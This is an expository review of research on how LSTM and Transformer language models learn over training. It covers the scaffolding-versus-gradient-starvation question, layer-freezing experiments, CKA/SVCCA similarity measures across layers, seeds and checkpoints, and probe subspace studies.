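In English, "either" predicts a later "or", whatever comes between them. Saphra and Lopez (2020), in *LSTMs Compose—and Learn—Bottom-Up*, built an artificial version of this rule to test whether an LSTM uses familiar short sequences to learn longer dependencies.

The base text was a million tokens drawn uniformly from a vocabulary of 1,000 symbols, so it had no structure of its own. Then 1,000 instances of the rule were inserted, each an opening symbol, a span of $k$ ordinary symbols and a closing symbol. The spans came from a list of 100 random phrases, so each phrase appeared ten times inside the rule. In a second training set, each phrase also appeared 1,000 times outside the rule, often enough for the model to memorise it. The model was a one-layer LSTM with 200 units.

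| | Unfamiliar phrases | Familiar phrases |
|---|---|---|
| Times each phrase appears inside the rule | 10 | 10 |
| Times each phrase appears elsewhere | about 0 | 1,000 |
| How often the closing symbol follows the phrase | nearly always | about 1% |
| Learning the closing symbol after the training phrases | slower | faster |
| Predicting the closing symbol after new random phrases | learns to | never learns to |

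Familiar phrases sped up learning, but the resulting model needed a familiar phrase to predict the closing symbol. An earlier version of the study, *Word Interdependence Exposes How LSTMs Compose Representations* (Saphra and Lopez, 2020), also found that this model reached a lower peak on the training phrases and was brittle to overtraining.

The model trained on familiar phrases had still learned to associate the opening symbol with the closing one. Saphra and Lopez tested both models on new phrases using contextual decomposition, which approximately splits an LSTM's hidden state into the contribution of chosen words and that of everything else. The opening symbol's contribution alone predicted the closing symbol earlier in training in the familiar-phrase model than in the model trained on unfamiliar phrases. With spans of eight symbols, however, the familiar-phrase model's probability for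 the closing symbol rose substantially with each symbol of the phrase, while the other model gave it a high probability from the opening symbol alone.

To measure how much the opening symbol and the phrase depend on each other, they defined the interdependence of two sets of words $A$ and $B$:

$$DI(A,B) = \frac{\|h_{A\cup B} - (h_A + h_B)\|_2}{\|h_{A\cup B}\|_2},$$

where $h_A$ is the contribution of $A$ to the hidden state. If the contributions are (1, 0) and (0, 1) and the two sets together contribute (1, 1), the interdependence is 0. If together they contribute (2, 2), it is 0.5. Interdependence between the opening symbol and the phrase was much higher in the familiar-phrase model, and it increased throughout training. Saphra and Lopez conclude that the LSTM builds the long connection on top of the short sequence instead of learning it independently.

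The measure relies on how contextual decomposition divides credit between words and their interactions. The approximation error for the whole hidden state was under $10^{-5}$ of the output scores, but Saphra and Lopez acknowledge that this figure doesn't cover errors in how the credit is divided.

They also discuss another explanation for the faster learning. The gradient has to travel back through the phrase to connect the closing symbol to the opening one. An unpredictable phrase produces large errors at every step, which dominate the gradient and delay learning of the rule. They confirmed that gradients within familiar phrases were smaller. The speed-up alone is therefore weak evidence that the LSTM builds on short sequences, and the argument relies mainly on interdependence and the failure to generalise.

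The fixed length of the span may also matter. The closing symbol always comes $k$ symbols after the opening one, so the model has to keep track of position. A memorised phrase makes this easy because its last symbol marks where it ends, but a model that relies on that symbol will fail on new phrases. In English, the distance between "either" and "or" varies, so a model can't learn the rule by counting.

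If the corpus stayed at a million tokens, the familiar phrases would also fill most of the training text. For $k = 8$, 100 phrases repeated 1,000 times come to 800,000 tokens. The two models would then have differed in how predictable their whole corpus was, as well as in the phrases inside the rule.

The same paper includes an experiment with an LSTM trained on English text from WikiText-2. Among word pairs the same distance apart in a sentence, interdependence was broadly lower for pairs further apart in the syntax tree. This is evidence that trained LSTMs combine words partly according to syntax, but it doesn't show the order in which they learned to do so.

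### Scaffolding or gradient starvation

If a language model learns part of speech before topic, as the tagger similarity curves suggest, there are at least three possible reasons. The simplest is that local patterns are more frequent and more consistent. A determiner followed by a noun occurs in almost every sentence, while "either ... or" is rare, and Saphra and Lopez found that their model needed more examples to learn the rule over longer spans. The other two are that learning local structure helps the model learn longer dependencies (scaffolding), or that it interferes with learning them (gradient starvation).

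Tachet des Combes, Pezeshki and colleagues (2018), in *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks*, analysed gradient starvation in a small classifier. Every example in one class contains a common feature, and a fraction $\lambda$ of them also contain a rarer one. Neither feature occurs in the other class, so each is enough to identify the class. Let $a$ and $b$ be the strengths with which the network has learned the common and the rare feature, and let $z$ be its output weight. The rare feature then grows at the rate

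$$b' = \frac{\lambda z}{1 + e^{z(a+b)}}.$$

As $a$ grows, the denominator grows and $b$ almost stops changing, because the network already classifies those examples correctly. They prove that if training stops when the network reaches confidence $1-\delta$ on the whole class, its confidence on an example with only the rare feature is at most

$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-\lambda \log\frac{1-\delta}{\delta}}}.$$

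With $\lambda = 0.1$ and 99.99% confidence in the class, the bound is 72%. A bound of 99% would require $\delta$ to be about $10^{-20}$.

They also trained a network to distinguish cats from dogs after brightening the dog pictures and darkening the cat pictures. It scored 100% on modified test images but 43.2% on the originals, which is worse than guessing. In a smaller example from *Gradient Starvation* (2020), slightly shifting the data points let a network separate two classes along one axis, and the network then ignored the other axis.

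Brightness alone was enough to bring the loss close to zero in these examples, but part of speech alone is not enough in language modelling. A model that could only narrow the next word to 8,000 equally likely nouns would have a loss of 9.0, compared with 9.9 for a uniform guess over the whole vocabulary. Plenty of gradient would remain for learning which nouns suit the topic. Gradient starvation is more plausible where local context predicts the exact word, as when "United" precedes "States", because topic can add little there.

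Gradient clipping could have a similar effect. Saphra and Lopez limited the L2 norm of the gradient to 0.25 when training their Wikipedia model. If frequent local errors produced a large gradient, clipping would also shrink the updates for other features. This would delay the learning of topic even if the model did not first use part of speech to explain the data.

The three explanations predict different results if we intervene in training:

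| Intervention | Scaffolding | Gradient starvation | Frequency alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop the model from representing part of speech | topic develops later or less well | topic develops earlier | little change |
| Make short spans more familiar | long dependencies develop earlier but depend on those spans | long dependencies develop later | little change |
| Make long dependencies more frequent | they develop earlier, but still after the short patterns they build on | they develop earlier | they develop earlier |

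The artificial-text experiment is an example of the second intervention. The earlier learning and high interdependence support scaffolding, but the failure to generalise resembles starvation, since little gradient remains for learning the general rule once the model can predict the closing symbol from the opening symbol and a familiar phrase together. Both effects could occur in the same model.

The result of this experiment is harder to extend to part of speech and topic, because the artificial symbols have no grammatical categories and a topic isn't a dependency between two fixed words. Saphra acknowledges in the thesis that there is no causal evidence that scaffolding explains the order in which the model learns part of speech and topic. The first intervention in the table could provide that evidence.

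### Freezing layers during training

The order in which layers settle is easier to test by intervention, since a researcher can stop updating a layer. After observing that lower layers settled first in their image networks, Raghu and colleagues proposed freeze training, which stops updating lower layers one after another while the rest of the network continues to learn. In their convolutional network, they froze each layer after a fraction of total training time equal to the layer's number divided by the number of layers, so the third layer of ten would freeze after 30% of training. In their residual network, they froze whole blocks on the same kind of schedule.

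Freezing layers saved computation, because frozen layers need no gradients, and it appeared to improve accuracy on new images. Raghu and colleagues compare it to early stopping with a different stopping point for each layer. They averaged the curves over ten runs, so the result is unlikely to come from a single favorable random seed.

Freezing a layer directly tests whether the network needs that layer's later changes, which a similarity curve does not. These image networks evidently didn't need the later changes in their lower layers, but they might not have needed the late changes in their upper layers either. To show that the order matters, the experiment would need a control that froze upper layers first on the same schedule.

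In the closest experiment on an LSTM language model, *Train your classifier first* (2021) froze the topmost layer of a trained AWD-LSTM, rather than the lower ones, and retrained the layers below it on WikiText-2. Test perplexity fell from 65.6 to between 65.2 and 65.3 in three runs. The gain is consistent but small, and an earlier study with the same architecture had reported 65.8 for the ordinary model.

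This experiment does not test the order in which the recurrent layers settle. The model used the same weights for its input embeddings and its softmax, so freezing the softmax also froze the embeddings, and only the LSTM layers between them trained again. The frozen weights also came from a completed training run, so the result can't show whether they would have settled early during ordinary training.

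Other work has built or frozen networks from the bottom up for practical reasons. *Deep LSTM for Large Vocabulary Continuous Speech Recognition* (2017) trained a one-layer LSTM and used it to initialise the first layer of a two-layer one, because randomly initialised deep LSTMs easily get stuck in poor solutions. *AutoFreeze* (2021) freezes layers of BERT while fine-tuning it on a new task. It cites SVCCA curves to justify freezing earlier layers first, but decides when to freeze each layer based on how much the size of its gradient has changed.

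No one seems to have published a freeze-training experiment on an LSTM language model that compares the two freezing orders. The model of Saphra and Lopez would be a good case, because its h2 settled slightly before h1. A researcher could freeze h1 after epoch 5 in one set of runs and h2 in another, then compare the final validation loss. If h2 finishes learning first, freezing it should raise the loss less than freezing h1.

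## The same measurements on Transformers

An LSTM has to fit everything it keeps from earlier text into its hidden state and cell state, but a Transformer has no recurrent state. At each word, attention takes a weighted average of vectors for the words in the passage, with weights that depend on their content, so information from fifty words back doesn't have to survive fifty updates. A small feed-forward network, the multilayer perceptron (MLP), then transforms the result at each word separately. Like an LSTM layer, a Transformer layer outputs one vector per word, so SVCCA and CKA apply to it in the same way.

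The Transformer results mostly agree with the early LSTM studies that lower layers settle first, but they are mixed on whether local structure is learned before topic. Nobody seems to have repeated the comparison with separately trained taggers.

### Layers that add to a shared stream

In the LSTM of Saphra and Lopez, the second layer's output replaces the first layer's. In a Transformer, each layer adds its output to its input. Diehl Martinez and colleagues write layer $l$ as

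$$x' = x_{l-1} + \text{Attention}(x_{l-1}), \qquad x_l = x' + \text{MLP}(x').$$

The running total $x_l$ is the residual stream, and it makes neighbouring layers similar regardless of what they have learned. If the stream has variance 1 in every direction and a layer adds an unrelated update with variance 0.1, then linear CKA between the stream before and after that layer is $1/1.1 = 0.91$, and every canonical correlation is $1/\sqrt{1.1} = 0.95$. After ten such layers, CKA with the original stream falls to 0.5.

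Phang, Liu and Bowman (2021), in *Fine-Tuned Transformers Show Clusters of Similar Representations Across Layers*, found this kind of pattern in ALBERT, a variant of BERT. Adjacent layers had high CKA scores, and scores fell gradually as layers got farther apart. ALBERT also uses the same weights in every layer, so the residual stream may not be the only cause.

The stream may also explain why the similarity between layers changes in opposite directions in the two architectures. In the LSTM, SVCCA scores between layers of the same model rose during training. *Logic Before Language* (2026) compared a Transformer's layers with one another during pretraining and found high CKA across many pairs of layers at early checkpoints, but lower scores between distant layers and clearer blocks of similar layers at later ones. An untrained Transformer carries much the same word vectors through all its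 layers, so training can hardly make them more alike. An untrained LSTM layer mixes its input through random weights and gates, so the layers probably start further apart. However, the two studies used different scores, and nobody has computed both on both architectures.

Researchers can avoid much of the built-in similarity between layers by comparing what each layer adds to the residual stream instead of the stream itself. Diehl Martinez and colleagues did this when they tested which layers converge first.

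### Lower layers settle first in Pythia

Diehl Martinez and colleagues used five of the Pythia models, from 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters, and recorded the attention and MLP outputs of every layer at checkpoints from step 0 to the final step 143,000. They then computed linear CKA between each checkpoint and the final one.

Earlier layers approached their final state faster than later ones at every model size. Larger models also approached their final state faster. After 20% of training, the average score in the largest model was 0.8 for MLP outputs and 0.7 for attention outputs, compared with about 0.5 in the two smallest.

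This agrees with the bottom-up order that Raghu and colleagues and Morcos and colleagues found in LSTMs, but not with the slight lead of h2 over h1 in the larger LSTM. It also weakens one explanation for that lead, that a large corpus removes the bottom-up order. Pythia's training text has 207 billion tokens, about 900 times as many as Saphra and Lopez's Wikipedia corpus, and the order is still there. Checkpoint spacing remains a plausible explanation, as does depth, since even the smallest of these Pythia models has six layers.

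Some of the earlier cautions still apply. The learning rate falls for all layers at once, here along a cosine curve, and linear CKA mostly reflects the high-variance directions. Diehl Martinez and colleagues also used one training run per model size. Unlike Saphra and Lopez, they scored the untrained model, so their curves begin before training.

Their explanation for the slower layers involves effective rank, a measure of how many directions a weight matrix really uses. If $\sigma_k$ are the matrix's singular values and $p_k = \sigma_k / \sum_j \sigma_j$, the effective rank is

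$$\exp\Big(-\sum_k p_k \log p_k\Big).$$

Effective rank equals the number of singular values if they are all the same and falls towards 1 if one dominates. Layers with a higher effective rank relative to their width tended to settle early. For attention weights, the correlation between high relative effective rank and early settling (each treated as yes or no) was 1.00 in the smallest model and 0.73 in the largest, but the 1.00 is based on only six layers. For MLP weights, the correlation fell from 0.63 to 0.11. Diehl Martinez and colleagues describe the link as purely correlational.

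Representations can also stop changing well before a model stops improving. Park (2026), in *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks*, trained small Transformers on questions about 5,075 real cities, such as the distance between two of them. The models received city codes and answers but no coordinates. The arrangement of the cities in the models' representations was essentially fixed after about the first 15% of training, while the loss kept falling and accuracy kept rising.

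That is the reverse of the LSTM result, where probe accuracy was flat while the layers kept changing. However, Park's evidence for the fixed arrangement comes from plots of the representations and linear probes for the coordinates, not from CKA between checkpoints, so directions that the plots and probes don't capture could have kept changing. The result is compatible with early settling, but it doesn't show the order in which the layers settled.

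### What happens when the task changes

Fine-tuning, which continues training on a new task, can also change some layers more than others. In *Emergent Semantic Role Understanding in Language Models*, Griffiths and Musolesi (2026) pretrained four Transformers on about 103 million tokens of Wikipedia, then fine-tuned them to answer questions about who did what to whom. After each epoch of fine-tuning, they computed CKA between each layer and the same layer in the pretrained model. CKA fell to between 0.25 and 0.49 in the deeper layers, while the early layers stayed similar to the pretrained ones.

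The direction matches the bottom-up pattern, but the scores compare each layer with its state at the start of the new training rather than at the end. A low score in an upper layer shows that the new task changed that layer a lot, but doesn't show that the layer was still changing when pretraining stopped.

Touchent and de la Clergerie (2026), in *A Causal Language Modeling Detour Improves Encoder Continued Pretraining*, found a case where the lower layers changed most. They started from ModernBERT-type models, which learn by filling in masked words using the text on both sides. They switched one group temporarily to next-word prediction on biomedical text and then back to masked-word prediction, while a comparison group stayed on masked-word prediction throughout. For each layer, they measured the difference between the two groups as one minus CKA and compared it with the difference between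 two masked-word models trained from different seeds.

In layers 0 to 7, the switch changed representations more than nine times as much as a change of seed did. Change is measured as one minus CKA, which cannot exceed 1, so the seed alone must have changed those layers by less than about 0.11. The average difference between seeds over the whole model was 0.497, so most of it must be in the higher layers. With the usual training objective, lower layers are therefore much more reproducible than higher ones, which fits the idea that the lower layers have already settled.

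But the lower layers had settled only for that objective. The difference in the switched models stayed at about 0.565 through 8 billion more tokens of masked-word training. The switch improved results on eight French biomedical tasks by an average of 2.8 points. When Touchent and de la Clergerie froze layers 0 to 7 during next-word prediction, this gain disappeared, but it remained when they froze layers 8 to 14 instead. This is stronger evidence than a similarity curve because it shows that the changes in the lower layers mattered for performance. It also shows that a layer can be stable without having reached its best possible state.

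### How alike two training runs are

Saphra and Lopez took their ceiling of about 0.64 from a single pair of LSTMs. Transformer studies have since compared many more runs.

*Inference-Time Decomposition of Activations (ITDA)* (2025) repeated the layer-matching test of Kornblith and colleagues on five training runs each of GPT-2 small and GPT-2 medium, using the residual stream. The table gives the percentage of layers that each method matched correctly.

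| Method | GPT-2 small | GPT-2 medium |
|---|---|---|
| SVCCA | 50% | 44% |
| Linear CKA | 69% | 61% |
| ITDA | 88% | 89% |

ITDA describes a layer by a dictionary of example words whose vectors are enough to approximate the others, and scores two layers by the share of examples their dictionaries have in common. When used to match layers between networks, SVCCA picks the wrong layer about half the time. Many of these misses may be off by only one layer, since the residual stream makes neighbouring layers alike, but the accuracy figure counts all misses the same. The error rate matters for any comparison with a tagger, where the researcher has to decide which layers of the two networks correspond.

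The ceiling can also differ between parts of the same layer. In *Unraveling Syntax*, Schulz, Mitropolsky and Poggio (2026) trained two-layer Transformers from 30 random seeds on an artificial grammar resembling Python. Linear CKA, averaged over all 435 pairs of runs, was about 0.25 for attention layers and 0.54 for MLP layers. When they first trained the models for 20 epochs on one component of the grammar, the attention score rose to 0.30 and the MLP score fell to 0.51. A score of 0.3 against a tagger would therefore be at the ceiling for attention but well below it for the MLP.

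Park found that models trained on one geographic task differed a good deal between seeds. Models trained on two or three tasks were much more alike, with CKA of about 0.85 in layers 4 to 6, even when the models had no task in common. A tagger is a single-task network, so a language model's similarity to it could depend heavily on the tagger's seed.

### Local structure and topic

The closest Transformer evidence on what a model learns first combines probes with a measure of similarity between them. Müller-Eberstein, van der Goot and colleagues (2023), in *Subspace Chronicles*, used BERT models trained from five random seeds, with extra checkpoints from the first 20,000 updates. For each of nine tasks, they trained a linear probe at every checkpoint and treated its weight matrix, with one row per unit and one column per class, as a subspace of the hidden states. If $Q_A$ and $Q_B$ are matrices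 whose columns are perpendicular unit vectors spanning two such subspaces, the angles between the subspaces are

$$\phi_i = \arccos \sigma_i\!\left(Q_A^\top Q_B\right),$$

where $\sigma_i$ is the $i$-th singular value. Smaller angles mean more similar subspaces.

Between 1,000 and 10,000 updates, the subspaces rotated by around 45° from one checkpoint to the next. By the end of training, the angle was 5° to 20°. The subspaces kept rotating after probe performance had flattened, which supports the view that representations can really change while probe performance stays flat. Some of the rotation could come from noise in probe training, but the small angles late in training suggest this noise is limited.

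The probe scores support only half of the LSTM order. Part of speech reached 90% of its final score within about 10,000 updates, while syntactic dependencies and coreference (which words refer to the same thing) took until about 100,000. But topic was learned as early as part of speech. Topic may have been easier to detect here because the labels are the discussion groups that posts come from, not Wikipedia articles, and because BERT reads the words on both sides. Even so, language models don't always learn topic late.

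These angles are unreliable for comparing models trained from different seeds. Müller-Eberstein and colleagues found angles above 80° between such models and inferred that initial conditions affect representations more than small differences in the training data do. SVCCA's canonical correlations are also cosines of angles, but between subspaces of a space with one dimension per word, which is the same for both networks. Probe subspaces lie in a space with one dimension per unit, and units in separately initialised networks don't correspond. Two unrelated 20-dimensional subspaces of BERT's 768-unit space, the size of a subspace for 20 topics, would typically be at an angle of about 81°. So two models could encode topic identically, up to a rotation, and still have angles above 80° between their subspaces.

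van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025), in *PolyPythias*, applied the same method to Pythia models of five sizes, with ten seeds for each. The angle between consecutive checkpoints rose until about step 1,000, stayed level until about step 10,000 and then declined to around 20°. They write that the learning phases follow similar trajectories to those of the LSTM. The resemblance is loose, since a fast phase followed by a slow one is common to most training runs, and they describe most tasks as improving over the same period instead of one after another.

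They also note that the angles roughly follow the learning rate, which peaks at about step 2,000. Müller-Eberstein and colleagues found that the angles they measured didn't strictly follow the learning rate. Checkpoint spacing may also contribute, because the gaps between Pythia's early checkpoints keep doubling, which gives the subspaces more time to turn.

In both studies, most of the rapid learning happened between 1,000 and 10,000 updates, although the models saw very different amounts of text per update. This timing raises a problem for the LSTM results.

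| Model | Tokens per update | Tokens after 10,000 updates | Earliest checkpoint after training began |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM of Saphra and Lopez | 1,400 | 14 million | about 160,000 updates |
| BERT | about 13,300 | 133 million | within the first 20,000 updates |
| Pythia | about 2.1 million | 21 billion | 1 update |

If the number of updates determines when the rapid phase ends, the LSTM's rapid phase would have ended about 6% of the way through its first epoch, long before the first checkpoint, and its curves would show only the slow phase. The LSTM may have needed more updates, because an update on 1,400 tokens is much noisier than one on 2 million, but its rapid phase could have taken about sixteen times as many and still ended within the first epoch.

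Schulz and colleagues studied the order of learning in a more controlled setting, using artificial grammars. They proved that a language model's loss on such a grammar splits into a sum of losses on its component grammars, which let them plot each part separately. Small Transformers improved on all the components in parallel instead of mastering simple ones first. This is evidence against a general rule that models learn small pieces before the structures that contain them, but it comes only from small models and a few hand-built grammars. Schulz and colleagues note that Cagnetta and Wyart (2024) found the opposite when they trained Transformers to predict only the last symbol of a sequence. Those models learned in stages, using symbols further and further from the end, which is closer to the LSTM result. Learning in stages seems to depend on the training task as well as the architecture.

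### Separately trained taggers

Saphra wrote in 2021 that the tagger comparison could extend easily to any Transformer language model. The tagger would predict the tag of the word the language model has to predict, which is the next word for a model like GPT-2 and the masked word for a model like BERT. A researcher would then apply SVCCA to, for example, the feed-forward outputs of each layer. The layer adds these outputs to the stream, so comparing them avoids much of the similarity that the stream creates.

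Saphra also suggested comparing the attention weights of the two networks. At each word, an attention head assigns weights $p_i$ to the words it reads, and the weights sum to 1. If the corresponding head in the other network assigns weights $q_i$, their Kullback–Leibler divergence is

$$\sum_i p_i \log \frac{p_i}{q_i},$$

which is zero when the two heads attend in exactly the same way. An LSTM offers nothing comparable, so this would be new evidence about whether tagging and word prediction draw on the same context. The difficulty is that each layer has several heads, and head 3 in one network need not correspond to head 3 in another. SVCCA handles the equivalent problem for units, but a divergence between two heads does not, so the researcher would have to match the heads first.

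None of the Transformer studies above tries this proposal, though it is simple enough that someone may have done so without attracting much notice. The closest work is by Müller-Eberstein and colleagues, whose probe subspaces link changes in a representation to part of speech and topic. Because a probe takes the language model's own hidden states as input, its subspace can show that the model's part-of-speech directions have moved, but not whether a network trained only on parts of speech would represent the same words similarly.
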